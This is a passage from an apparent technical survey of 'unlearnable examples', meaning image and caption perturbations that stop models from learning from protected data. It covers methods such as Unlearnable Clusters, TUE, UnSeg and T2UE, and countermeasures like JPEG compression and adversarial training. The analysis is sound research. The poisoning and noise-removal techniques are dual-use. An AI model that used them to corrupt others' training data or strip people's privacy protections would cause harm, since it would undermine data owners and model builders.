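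The model failed to learn useful features only when all of WebFace was protected. Its AUROC on photographs from another dataset then fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. A platform that adds noise to every picture before publishing it could perhaps achieve this for its own data. One person can't protect a whole dataset, so adding noise to their own pictures offers little protection against a system that can compare a new photograph with an old one.

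The person also has to know how the company will label the pictures. Noise that minimizes the loss for predicting a person's identity may do little against a model that predicts age. Later methods try to remove this limitation.

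## Unlearnable images without known labels or a known task

Suppose a family protects its album with error-minimizing noise, using one pattern per person, and a company uses the album to train a classifier for smiles. Everyone smiles in some pictures and not in others, so the patterns barely help predict whether someone is smiling, and the model has to learn from the faces.

The shortcut would probably still work if the company used broader labels, such as "adult" and "child", because a model could lower its loss by learning which patterns belong to adults. The problem arises mainly when labels cut across the protector's groups or divide them more finely.

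### Grouping pictures by their features

*Unlearnable Clusters* (2022), whose authors include Ma and Jiang, proposes a method that doesn't use labels at all:

1. Run every picture through a surrogate model and record its features.
2. Sort the pictures into groups with similar features, using the standard k-means algorithm. The experiments used ten groups.
3. For each group, learn a single noise pattern that moves the features of its pictures towards the center of a different group.
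4. Add the pattern to every picture in the group.

If $C_i$ is a group of pictures, $f_s$ the surrogate's feature extractor, $\mu_{g(i)}$ the center of the wrong group chosen for $C_i$, and $d$ a measure of distance, the pattern $\delta_i$ solves

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{x\in C_i} d\big(f_s(x+\delta_i),\,\mu_{g(i)}\big).$$

A small generator network produces the pattern, and each group has its own generator. The noise limit $\epsilon$ was 16/255.

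The protector doesn't know which model the company will train, so the paper also uses CLIP as the surrogate. CLIP learned from captioned images of many subjects, so its features should suit more kinds of images than the features of a classifier with a fixed list of classes.

The patterns can't work only as shortcuts to the labels. On a dataset with 100 classes of equal size, a model that used only ten patterns could make at most ten different predictions, so it would be right at most 10% of the time even on its training pictures. To lower the loss further, it has to use the pictures' content. The noise probably interferes with that content much as adversarial noise does, by making the model associate the features of one group with labels from another.

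The tests used images of pets, cars, flowers, food and scenes, as well as the first 100 classes of ImageNet. Some tests changed the labels after the protector added the noise. Others trained models on the commercial platforms Microsoft Azure and Baidu's PaddlePaddle. According to *Unlearnable Clusters*, the method remained effective in these settings, while earlier methods failed when the labels changed. The platform tests are useful because the researchers had less control over the training than in their other experiments.

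However, the target models in those experiments started from random weights, while a company would often start from a pretrained model. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) identifies pretraining as a weakness of unlearnable examples. The countermeasures in the original tests were four kinds of data augmentation, which are probably easier to withstand than adversarial training.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also object in *One for All* that the groups k-means finds depend on its starting point and on the number of groups, and that training a separate generator for each group is inefficient. They add that the generators work mainly on the dataset they were made for.

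Their alternative is one generator for all pictures. It takes a picture $x$ and its CLIP embedding, and produces noise that moves the protected picture $x'$ towards an unrelated text concept and away from similar ones. With $E_I$ and $E_T$ for CLIP's image and text encoders, $\hat{x}$ for the unrelated concept and $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_k$ for the similar ones, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=d\big(E_I(x'),E_T(\hat{x})\big)-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}d\big(E_I(x'),E_T(\tilde{x}_j)\big).$$

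For a picture of a dog, the similar concepts might include "puppy" and the unrelated one might be "bridge". Chen and colleagues report that the noise works on new datasets and with different labels.

### Transfer between training methods and datasets

A company can also avoid the noise by first training without labels. In contrastive training on pictures alone, the model receives two randomly altered versions of each picture and learns to give them similar features. The company can then train a linear classifier on those features, which is called *linear probing*.

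Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, tested this on CIFAR-10. Error-minimizing noise reduced accuracy from 93.79% to 14.74% with ordinary training, but only from 90.04% to 89.79% with SimCLR, a common contrastive method. Most of the team was at Michigan State University, and only Ma was at Fudan.

Their method, TUE, makes noise that is easy to learn from in both kinds of training. For contrastive training, the noise makes it easy to match two versions of the same picture. For ordinary training, it forms a tight cluster for each class, far from the clusters of other classes. If $\sigma_i$ is the average distance between the noise patterns in class $i$ and their center, $d_{i,j}$ the distance between the centers of classes $i$ and $j$, and $M$ the number of classes, the second part of the loss is

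$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSD}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{i,j}}.$$

If the points in each of two classes are an average distance of 1 from their own class's center, the ratio is 0.5 when the centers are 4 apart and 0.2 when they are 10 apart. A lower ratio means a linear model can separate the classes more easily.

The full objective adds this to the contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$, with a weight $\lambda$:

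$$\min_\theta\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta(T_1(x_i+\delta_i)),\,f_\theta(T_2(x_i+\delta_i))\big)+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSD}}.$$

Here $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the random alterations, such as cropping. As with the original noise, the procedure alternates between training the surrogate and adjusting the noise.

The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. MoCo and SimSiam are two other contrastive methods. The contrastive noise comes from an earlier method by He and colleagues.

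| Noise | Ordinary training | SimCLR | MoCo | SimSiam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.79% | 90.04% | 89.90% | 90.59% |
| Error-minimizing | 14.74% | 89.79% | 89.18% | 91.43% |
| Synthetic patterns | 19.23% | 88.93% | 89.32% | 91.54% |
| Contrastive | 92.62–93.50% | 47.78% | 44.24% | 30.43% |
| TUE | 10.03–10.67% | 52.38% | 63.38% | 35.57% |

TUE was the only method that worked against both kinds of training. Its protection against contrastive training is partial, since a model that is 63.38% accurate on ten classes has still learned a good deal. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to about 1% with ordinary training and to 6.17–23.6% with contrastive training.

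Ren and colleagues also tested each version of TUE on the same contrastive method they used to make it, so the table doesn't show whether noise made with SimCLR would protect pictures from MoCo. This matters because a person posting pictures can't know which method a company will use.

The second kind of transfer is between datasets. Noise made for one collection could protect another without any new optimization. On a collection of house numbers, error-minimizing noise made for those pictures reduced accuracy to 11.64%, but noise made for CIFAR-10 reduced it only to 27.59%. TUE noise made for CIFAR-10 reduced it to between 9.77% and 11.29%. If the new dataset has more pictures or classes than the old one, the protector can create extra noise by blending existing patterns:

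$$\delta^*=\alpha\delta_i+(1-\alpha)\delta_j.$$

Blending two patterns from the same class gives noise for another picture in that class, while blending patterns from different classes gives noise for a new class.

The synthetic patterns of Yu and colleagues, which take little compute to generate, transferred to the house numbers just as well, holding accuracy to 9.58%. TUE's advantage over them is that it protects against contrastive training, but the tests on new datasets used only ordinary training, so it is unclear whether that protection still holds when TUE's noise is transferred to a new dataset.

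TUE also needs to know the classes, because the second part of its loss depends on them. It would therefore probably not help the family whose album a company relabels by whether people are smiling. The 2022 version of the paper reports no tests of countermeasures, although contrastive training randomly alters the pictures, which tests whether the noise survives some changes.

### A noise generator for image segmentation

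A company might use the images for a task other than classifying whole pictures. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) used Taskonomy, a dataset with labels for many tasks, and found that unlearnable examples were still useful for training models on tasks such as semantic segmentation. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as "person" or "road". *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* (2025) aims to protect images across tasks.

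Sun, Ma and Jiang, who were at Fudan, and their colleagues designed noise specifically against segmentation in *UnSeg* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2024). Their noise generator is based on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever object a user indicates with a point, a box or a rough mask. The user indicates the object to protect in the same way, so they don't have to name it or know which class a company will give it.

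SAM's own weights stay fixed. The researchers add three small sets of trainable numbers, called noise tokens, to the part of SAM that draws outlines. If $F$ are the image features and $T$ the noise tokens after SAM has processed them, the noise is

$$\delta=\tanh(F\otimes T^{\top})\times\epsilon.$$

The $\tanh$ function always gives a value between −1 and 1, so the noise can't exceed $\epsilon$. The limit is 8/255 on the protected object and 2/255 elsewhere.

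The researchers alternate between training the generator and training a surrogate with the same architecture as SAM, updating each to minimize the surrogate's segmentation loss. They use 44,320 images with precise outlines of more than 1,000 kinds of object.

At full strength, the noise lowered the loss so quickly that the surrogate learned very little. Sun and colleagues therefore weakened the noise during training and restored it to full strength afterwards. They also relabeled the background as part of the object so the generator would affect the whole picture.

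They measured the effect of these changes with *intersection over union*, the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area that either covers. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 33%. The *mean intersection over union* (mIoU) averages this over all classes. On Pascal VOC, a standard segmentation dataset, a model trained on clean pictures had an mIoU of 70.6%. With neither change, the noise reduced it to 19%. Weaker noise during training lowered it to 7.2%, and adding the new background labels lowered it further to 6.2%. The new labels alone were much less effective, with an mIoU of 56.8%.

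The main tests used Mask2Former, a segmentation model, on three larger datasets. The table gives its *panoptic quality*, which measures how well it finds individual objects and regions and how accurately it outlines them. The CUDA method applies a different filter to the pictures in each class.

| Dataset | Clean pictures | Synthetic patterns | CUDA | UnSeg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADE20K | 39.7% | 18.6% | 10.7% | 11.7% |
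| COCO | 51.9% | 11.3% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Cityscapes | 62.1% | 30.1% | 51.6% | 5.7% |

UnSeg had the most consistent results, although CUDA did slightly better on ADE20K. UnSeg also worked for object detection, where a model draws boxes around objects. It cut the average precision of a detector trained on COCO from 48.7% to 6.1%. It protected large objects better than small ones, with precision falling to 2.4% for large objects and 9.3% for small ones.

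The protection depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. The abstract describes the surrogate as trained from scratch, but its image encoder started from weights that another model had learned from ImageNet without labels. When the researchers replaced it with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labels, Mask2Former's score on protected Cityscapes pictures rose from 5.7% to 42.5%. In a test on five classes, a generator with random starting weights protected every class better than the one that started from SAM's pretrained weights.

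Protection was weaker when Sun and colleagues added noise for only five of the object classes in Pascal VOC.

| Protected class | mIoU, clean pictures | mIoU, protected pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane | 80.9% | 30.5% |
| Bicycle | 35.6% | 16.4% |
| Bird | 84.4% | 58.6% |
| Boat | 65.8% | 19.1% |
| Bottle | 74.7% | 40.4% |

This is disappointing for someone who wants to hide one kind of object, since the model still handled birds fairly well, unlike the classifier trained on protected birds in CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues note that birds and bottles have simple shapes and textures, and leave the problem to future work.

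As in classification, adding protected pictures to clean training data barely improved the model. With 20% of Pascal VOC clean, the model's mIoU was 71.5% when it trained on the clean pictures alone and 72.4% when it also trained on the protected ones.

The researchers tried four countermeasures on a fully protected Pascal VOC. Without a countermeasure, the mIoU was 5.8%, compared with 75.1% for clean pictures. Blurring the pictures raised it only to 7.3%. Ordinary adversarial training raised it to 23.1%, and a version designed for segmentation to 28.5%. JPEG compression worked best, at 44.8%, recovering more than half of the lost performance with almost no effort. Many websites compress uploaded pictures anyway, so some of the protection could disappear before a company tries to remove it.

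### Protecting part of a time series

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples For Time Series*, apply error-minimizing noise to chosen parts of a recording, such as one speaker's words in a conversation. They try to make the loss the same as if those parts had been removed, so that the rest of the recording stays useful. The protector has to know the general architecture of the model that someone will train. Across ten datasets, average accuracy fell from 84.34% to 12.16% with noise on 20% of each recording, and to 7.66% with noise on half.

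Deleting half of each recording lowered accuracy by only 14 percentage points, while adding noise to half lowered it by 77. This suggests that the noise also made much of the remaining data useless, contrary to the method's aim. Some models were also far worse than random guessing. On BirdChicken, which has two classes, accuracy was 8.8% with noise on the whole recording, so reversing every prediction would give 91.2%. Jiang and colleagues report no tests of countermeasures and no computing times.

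### Computing cost per picture

The three image methods divide the work differently between preparation and individual pictures.

| Method | Preparation | Work for each picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearnable Clusters | Extract features, form groups and train ten generators | Add the group's pattern |
| TUE with SimCLR or SimSiam | Train a surrogate for 40 or 50 epochs | 4,000 noise adjustments |
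| TUE with MoCo | Train a surrogate for 200 epochs | 1,000 noise adjustments |
| UnSeg | Train the generator for about 80 GPU-hours | Run the generator once |

TUE adjusts each picture 4,000 times, in 200 rounds of 20 steps, and each step requires a gradient calculation. The ordinary classifiers in the same experiments trained for 200 epochs, so protecting a picture took about 20 times as many gradient calculations as training a classifier on it. Reusing existing noise on another dataset avoids nearly all of this work.

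UnSeg took about ten hours to train on eight GPUs. Spread over a million pictures, that is about 0.3 seconds of GPU time per picture, plus the time to run the generator. Someone who downloads a trained generator can skip the training, which makes this approach the most practical of the three for a private person. But a company could download the same generator, add noise to its own clean pictures and use the pairs to learn how to remove the noise.

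## Unlearnable data for contrastive and vision-language pretraining

A model like CLIP trains on captions instead of class labels, so it can't simply match a noise pattern with a label.

### The loss on one small batch

Suppose a training batch has three pictures with captions. The model gives picture $i$ and caption $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ for how well they match. Partway through training, the scores might be:

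| Picture | "a dog on a beach" | "a dog in the snow" | "a red bus" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beach dog | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Snow dog | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In each row, the model has to pick the right caption for a picture, and in each column the right picture for a caption. The *contrastive loss* for $N$ pairs averages its errors in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

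For the beach dog, the right caption gets a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^2+e^0)\approx0.71$, so the loss is 0.35. The loss is the same for the snow dog and 0.09 for the bus, so the average is about 0.26. A model that assigned equal probability to all three captions would have a loss of $\ln 3\approx1.10$.

If the protector puts one noise pattern on every dog picture and another on every bus picture, a model that used only the patterns could match the bus to its caption but could not tell the two dogs apart. Its loss would be $\ln 2\approx0.69$ on each dog and 0.46 on average over the three pictures. To lower the loss further, the model has to use the beach and the snow in the dog pictures. In a batch of 512 pictures from ten equal classes, the patterns alone could lower the loss only from 6.2, the chance level, to about 3.9.

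The same reasoning applies to contrastive training on images alone, where a second, randomly altered copy of each image replaces the caption.

### Contrastive poisoning

Two groups outside Fudan, neither of which included Ma or Jiang, did the earlier work on this problem. He, Zha and Katabi at MIT studied images alone in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2022). Liu, Jia and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and elsewhere studied captioned images in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* (2024).

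*Contrastive poisoning*, by He and colleagues, alternates between updating the noise and a surrogate model, like the original error-minimizing method, but uses the contrastive loss. Contrastive training heavily crops and recolors images, which could destroy the noise, so they compute the noise's gradient through these alterations.

Two of the training methods He and colleagues tested, MoCo and BYOL, process one copy of each picture with a *momentum encoder*, a slowly updated version of the network. Ordinary training sends no gradient through this encoder, but they send gradients through it when making the noise. For MoCo, this reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 55.1%.

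The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for a linear classifier trained on the model's features.

| Noise | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| Error-minimizing | 91.3% | 90.9% | 91.6% |
| Adversarial | 81.5% | 80.3% | 78.6% |
| Contrastive, per picture, made with SimCLR | 44.9% | 82.0% | 85.4% |
| Contrastive, per picture, made with BYOL | 65.1% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
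| Contrastive, per class, made with SimCLR | 68.0% | 68.4% | 67.2% |
| Contrastive, per class, made with BYOL | 60.7% | 61.8% | 56.9% |

Noise generated for each image with SimCLR gives little protection against MoCo or BYOL. Class-wise noise transfers much better and also reduces the accuracy of ordinary supervised training to about 10%, but generating it requires labels.

Class-wise noise works even though it can't help a model tell two dogs apart. The contrastive loss pulls matching copies of a picture together and pushes different pictures apart, and He and colleagues explain that their noise mainly makes the pulling easy. A pattern shared by all dogs can still help match two copies of one dog. After training, the model gave two copies of a poisoned picture almost the same features, while the features of two copies of a clean picture could be far apart.

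### Adding words to the caption

Liu and colleagues point out that synthetic patterns need classes, which captioned pictures don't have. Error-minimizing noise can work without classes, but it has to move each picture towards its own caption. It is harder for a model to learn to connect noise with thousands of different captions than with ten labels.

Their method, *multi-step error minimization* (MEM), adds a phrase of three or five tokens to the front of each caption. If $I$ is the picture, $T$ the caption, $\delta$ the noise, $t$ the added phrase and $f$ the surrogate, it solves

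$$\min_{\delta,\,t}\ \mathbb{E}_{(I,T)}\Big[\min_f\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(I+\delta,\ t\oplus T)\big)\Big],$$

where $\oplus$ joins the phrase to the caption. The procedure trains the surrogate, adjusts the noise and changes the phrase in turn. For the phrase, it uses the gradient to estimate which new words would lower the loss most, then tries the most promising ones. It also shuffles the captions while adjusting the noise but keeps each phrase with its picture, so that the noise becomes linked to the phrase.

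One caption produced this way begins "And lopez a girl in a pink shirt". Liu and colleagues can make the phrase more natural by limiting the choice of words, which weakens the protection somewhat.

They trained CLIP models from scratch on protected pairs and tested them on clean pairs. The table shows how often the right caption for a picture was among the model's top ten.

| Protection | Flickr8K | Flickr30K | MS-COCO |
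| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.7% | 46.5% | 65.1% |
| Adversarial noise | 12.9% | 36.7% | 63.8% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 13.8% | 9.6% | 1.7% |
| MEM, five added tokens | 3.8% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Random guessing | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The added phrase mattered most on Flickr8K, which has 6,000 training images. On MS-COCO, which has 82,783, error-minimizing noise on the images alone worked almost as well. Liu and colleagues suggest that captions in a larger collection lie closer together and that this makes the noise easier to learn.

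MEM also has an obvious weakness, because a company can delete the first few words of every caption.

### Noise from a written description

Most people don't have the hardware to compute the noise quickly, so they might have to send their photographs to a service, which defeats the purpose if the photographs are private. In *T2UE*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose generating the noise from a text description alone. The user sends a sentence such as "a dog on a beach", receives a noise pattern and adds it to the photograph at home. Five of the six authors, including Ma and Jiang, were at Fudan.

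The generator takes the description and a list of random numbers $z$:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the description into an embedding $e$.
2. The generator turns $z$ into a 4×4 grid with 512 channels.
3. Seven blocks enlarge and refine the grid, using the description to adjust each channel.
4. A final layer turns the result into noise of at most 8/255 per pixel.

If $h$ is the output of a layer, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each channel, the adjustment in the third step is

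$$h'=\gamma(e)\odot\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta(e).$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Small networks compute the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ from the embedding, so the same random numbers give different noise for a dog and a bus. The design comes from SSA-GAN, a model that generates pictures from text.

Training the generator $G$ does require pictures, but they come from the public MS-COCO dataset. For each pair, the generator makes noise from the caption and adds it to the picture. A pretrained CLIP model then computes the contrastive loss. CLIP stays fixed, and training changes only the generator's parameters $\theta_G$:

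$$\min_{\theta_G}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\{f_I(I_i+G(e_i,z_i))\},\ \{f_T(T_i)\}\big)\Big],$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The noise thus makes each picture match its caption more closely. A model trained on such pairs should learn to match the noise with the caption and neglect the picture's content.

"Zero-contact data protection" offers some privacy, but less than the term suggests. A description can contain private information, and a service that keeps a copy of the noise could subtract it from the published photograph. If users can run a generator at home, their photographs stay just as private with one that needs the picture, such as UnSeg.

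T2UE generated noise for Flickr30K in 1.8 hours, compared with 4.4 hours for error-minimizing noise and 42.4 hours for five-token MEM. The comparison excludes the 300 to 500 epochs needed to train T2UE's generator but includes the training of the model used to generate the adversarial noise.

### Retrieval and classification

Ma and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on protected pairs and evaluated them with the same top-ten measure. They tested MEM without its added phrase, as if the user had not changed the caption.

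| Protection | Flickr8K | Flickr30K | Tiny-MSCOCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.7% | 49.3% | 33.3% |
| MEM, noise only | 17.6% | 47.1% | 29.2% |
| Adversarial noise | 14.3% | 39.7% | 7.4% |
| T2UE | 11.6% | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 7.9% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Random guessing | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

T2UE clearly interferes with training, but the model still finds the right caption 18.2% of the time on Flickr30K, so it has learned a good deal. Error-minimizing noise protected better against caption retrieval on all three datasets. For retrieving the picture that matches a caption, T2UE protected slightly better only on Flickr8K, where the model succeeded 8.02% of the time, against 8.9% with error-minimizing noise.

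According to the paper, T2UE gives the strongest protection among methods that don't need the picture, but it is the only such method in this comparison. The Flickr results are the fairer test, because the generator was trained on MS-COCO, and its training data may include the pictures in Tiny-MSCOCO.

For classification, the user gives the generator a sentence such as "a photo of a dog". Keeping the sentence and the random numbers fixed produces one pattern per class (class-wise noise), and varying them produces a different pattern for each picture (sample-wise noise). On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 90.34% to 10.02% with class-wise noise and 13.76% with sample-wise noise. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 65.98% to 1.08% and 1.82%, respectively.

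These results are as good as those of error-minimizing noise, but the task is much easier because each class again has its own kind of noise. Synthetic patterns, which don't need the images either, left accuracy at 17.00% on CIFAR-10 and 1.89% on CIFAR-100. T2UE's noise was less reliable on VGG-11, where the sample-wise version left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 28.43%.

### When most of the data is unprotected

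Partial protection works somewhat differently in contrastive training. The next table gives He and colleagues' results for SimCLR on CIFAR-10.

| Share protected | Clean pictures only | All pictures, class-wise noise | All pictures, sample-wise noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 70.6% | 76.5% | 59.1% |
| 80% | 78.6% | 80.7% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 85.2% | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| 20% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 88.1% |
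| 5% | 89.5% | 89.8% | 89.6% |

When sample-wise noise protects 90% of the pictures, the protected ones harm the model, so a company would do better to discard them if it could identify them. The harm shrinks quickly as the protected share falls, and at 20% the noise makes almost no difference.

Ma and colleagues tested partial protection only for classification. Accuracy was 79.46% with class-wise T2UE noise on 20% of CIFAR-10 and 68.44% with noise on 80%. They conclude that partial poisoning works, but they don't report accuracy on the clean images alone. The unprotected baseline is also uncertain, because the model is a ResNet-50 in the table but a ResNet-18 in the text, and the two models' accuracies on unprotected images differ by almost five points.

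One person's pictures are a tiny share of a web-scale dataset. A thousand of them would be about 0.04% of CC3M, and far less of a dataset with billions of images. That could be enough to plant a backdoor in CLIP, but not to lower its general accuracy.

A more realistic aim is to keep the model from learning from that person's own pictures. In the picture-to-caption half of the loss, the push on a matching score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right caption. For the beach dog in the small batch, $1-p$ is 0.29. If noise raised the matching score from 3 to 8, $1-p$ would fall to 0.003, and the model would learn very little from the picture. But this works only if a model trained mostly on clean pairs responds to the noise. That is plausible for noise made with a pretrained CLIP, but Ma and colleagues didn't test it.

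### Cropping, recompression and new captions

In classification, T2UE withstood Cutout, Mixup and AutoAugment, with accuracy staying at or below 14.35% on CIFAR-10 and 2.06% on CIFAR-100. This improves on the original sample-wise noise, which Mixup weakened considerably. The researchers did not report separate tests of cropping or recompression, or any test of augmentation in CLIP training.

Contrastive poisoning survives cropping because SimCLR crops pictures throughout training, but other small changes can weaken it. Adding random noise of about 8/255 raised SimCLR's accuracy to 90.3% with class-wise poisoning and 54.1% with sample-wise poisoning. A slight blur raised it to 87.9% and 47.8%. JPEG compression, which also removes fine detail, undid more than half of UnSeg's effect, so T2UE's noise may well be vulnerable too. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) reports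 a more elaborate way to clean such pictures with a diffusion model.

A company can also replace the captions, which matters more for T2UE because its noise depends on the text. Ma and colleagues used an image-captioning model to write new captions.

| Dataset | No protection | T2UE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flickr8K | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Flickr30K | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Tiny-MSCOCO | 4.9% | 2.8% |

The T2UE paper describes its method as robust to new descriptions, but its evidence for this is weak. On Flickr30K, even without protection, the model found the right caption only 8.1% of the time, compared with 49.3% in the main test, so the noise had little room to lower accuracy. On Flickr8K, the noise had no effect on this measure. The paper also doesn't specify whether the noise was made from the old descriptions or the new ones. Only a test with noise made from the old ones would show what happens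 when a company rewrites the captions of pictures already online.

### Models that start with prior knowledge

The CLIP tests of T2UE all trained models from scratch, but a company can start from a public model. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained CLIP models on photographs of celebrities under invented names, so that the models couldn't rely on names learned in pretraining. MEM with three added tokens reduced the top-ten rate from 80.7% to 6.7% on a ResNet-50, the architecture used to make the noise. On a vision transformer, the rate fell only from 94.0% to 93.3%.

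*When Priors Backfire* (2026) finds a similar problem in classification. With a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy after training on protected CIFAR-10 was 61.82% for error-minimizing noise, 65.70% for the text-guided generator in *One for All* and 82.72% for TUE, compared with 84.10% for clean images. The pretrained model already extracts useful features, so it can map them to the labels without relying on the noise. The main comparison doesn't include T2UE.

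The paper's own method, BAIT, trains the noise to override those features. For example, it puts the pattern for "cat" on a picture of a dog and adjusts the pattern until the surrogate predicts "cat". On the published pictures, each class carries its own pattern. BAIT reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40% on CIFAR-10, but only to 20.77% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would score 1%. BAIT also needs the pictures and their labels.

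Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *To See is Not to Learn* that large vision-language models can still learn from the text when only the picture is protected, which would be a problem for T2UE. Their method, MMGuard, adds noise to the picture and a short phrase to the text, then steers the model's attention towards both. It uses several surrogate models because the protector doesn't know which model a company will fine-tune. They report that MMGuard worked on nine models and six datasets, and withstood data cleaning and adversarial training.

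Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel*, tested earlier methods on LLaVA-1.5. They fine-tuned it on 100 pictures of Donald Trump and asked it to identify him in others. It was right 97% of the time after training on clean pictures, 95% with error-minimizing noise and 98% with MEM. This is a hard test for noise because the model may already have known Trump's face, whereas it probably wouldn't know a private person's.

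Changing the captions worked much better. When Yi and colleagues replaced Trump's name with Joe Biden's, 20 pictures were enough to reduce accuracy to 0%. They say the captions contain no factual misinformation, but the model still learns to give the wrong name. The method is also of little use to someone who wants their own name under their photograph. A milder version that mentions both names left accuracy at 93.5% with 100 pictures.

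## Learning from protected data in spite of the noise

Adversarial training overcame most of the protection in the original tests of error-minimizing noise, but it is slow. Other researchers have since looked for faster ways to learn from the protected data, and for noise that better resists these methods.

### Adversarial training and robust noise

*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared several countermeasures on datasets in which every training picture had noise. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 under ordinary and adversarial training, measured on clean test pictures. The synthetic patterns come from Yu and colleagues and the adversarial noise from Fowl and colleagues.

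| Noise | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.3% | – | 78.8% | – |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 21.2% | 84.8% | 14.8% | 63.4% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 20.7% | 85.0% | 4.0% | 60.1% |
| Synthetic patterns | 15.0% | 80.2% | 4.1% | 58.1% |
| Adversarial | 7.8% | 83.0% | 8.6% | 61.4% |
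| Robust error-minimizing | 20.5% | 49.2% | 10.9% | 27.1% |

The last row is the reply from *Robust Unlearnable Examples*. Adversarial training looks for small changes that raise the loss, so the protector makes noise that keeps the loss low even after the worst such change, $\delta_a$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_{\|\delta_a\|_\infty\le\epsilon_a}\ell\big(f'_\theta(x+\delta+\delta_a),y\big)\Big].$$

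This increases the computation needed to make the noise, because the protector has to search for the worst change repeatedly while adjusting the noise. The noise limit $\epsilon$ should also be larger than $\epsilon_a$. If the noise raises a pixel from 120 to 128, a trainer who allows changes of 8 can bring it back to 120, while one who allows changes of 4 can only bring it down to 124. The protector has to guess how large a change the trainer will allow, and can't increase the noise much without making it visible.

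*Stable error-minimizing noise*, a later variant, saves computing time by making the noise withstand random changes rather than worst-case ones. In their 2026 comparison, Zhu and colleagues found that the original and robust noise gave relatively weak protection under ordinary training. With the stable variant, the model's accuracy on the training pictures was rather unstable, but that alone doesn't mean the protection failed.

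Robust noise also withstands common data augmentation. None of the four methods that Jiang and colleagues tried, including Mixup and Fast AutoAugment, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy above 26.8%. *Adversarial augmentation*, however, uses a stronger combination of augmentations. The trainer makes several randomly altered copies of each picture and trains on the copy with the highest loss. Jiang and colleagues made only one copy per picture, so they skipped the selection step. Accuracy still reached 90.8% for the original noise and 85.5% for robust noise, and the full method might do better.

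A more recent approach is to raise the *Bayes error*, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on the data. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), adversarial training still reached 74.5% accuracy on pictures protected this way. The paper calls such a model largely unusable because its accuracy is 21.5% lower than after training on the original pictures. That seems too optimistic about the protection, since a model that is right three times out of four could still be useful, and part of the drop probably comes from adversarial training itself.

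### Grayscale and JPEG compression

A company can also change the pictures before training. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested simple compression against 12 kinds of noise by converting pictures to grayscale, saving them as JPEG files or reducing the number of brightness levels. This restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% on average.

Grayscale conversion works well against noise that varies slowly across the picture, as error-minimizing noise does. For example, noise might raise a pixel's red value by 8 and lower its green value by 8. The standard conversion weights red by 0.299 and green by 0.587, so the gray value changes by only $8\times(0.299-0.587)\approx-2.3$. JPEG compression works better against fine-grained noise, because it discards much of a picture's fine detail.

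The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for each change from Jiang and colleagues. The first row matters because the changes also remove information from clean pictures.

| Noise | No change | Grayscale | JPEG | Fewer brightness levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.7% | 92.4% | 85.4% | 88.7% |
| Error-minimizing | 21.2% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 36.5% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 20.5% | 92.8% | 82.3% | 40.8% |
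| Synthetic patterns | 15.0% | 82.5% | 83.1% | 66.2% |

Neither error-minimizing noise nor robust noise had a measurable effect after grayscale conversion. The extra work of making robust noise withstand adversarial training did not help against this conversion, which takes almost no time.

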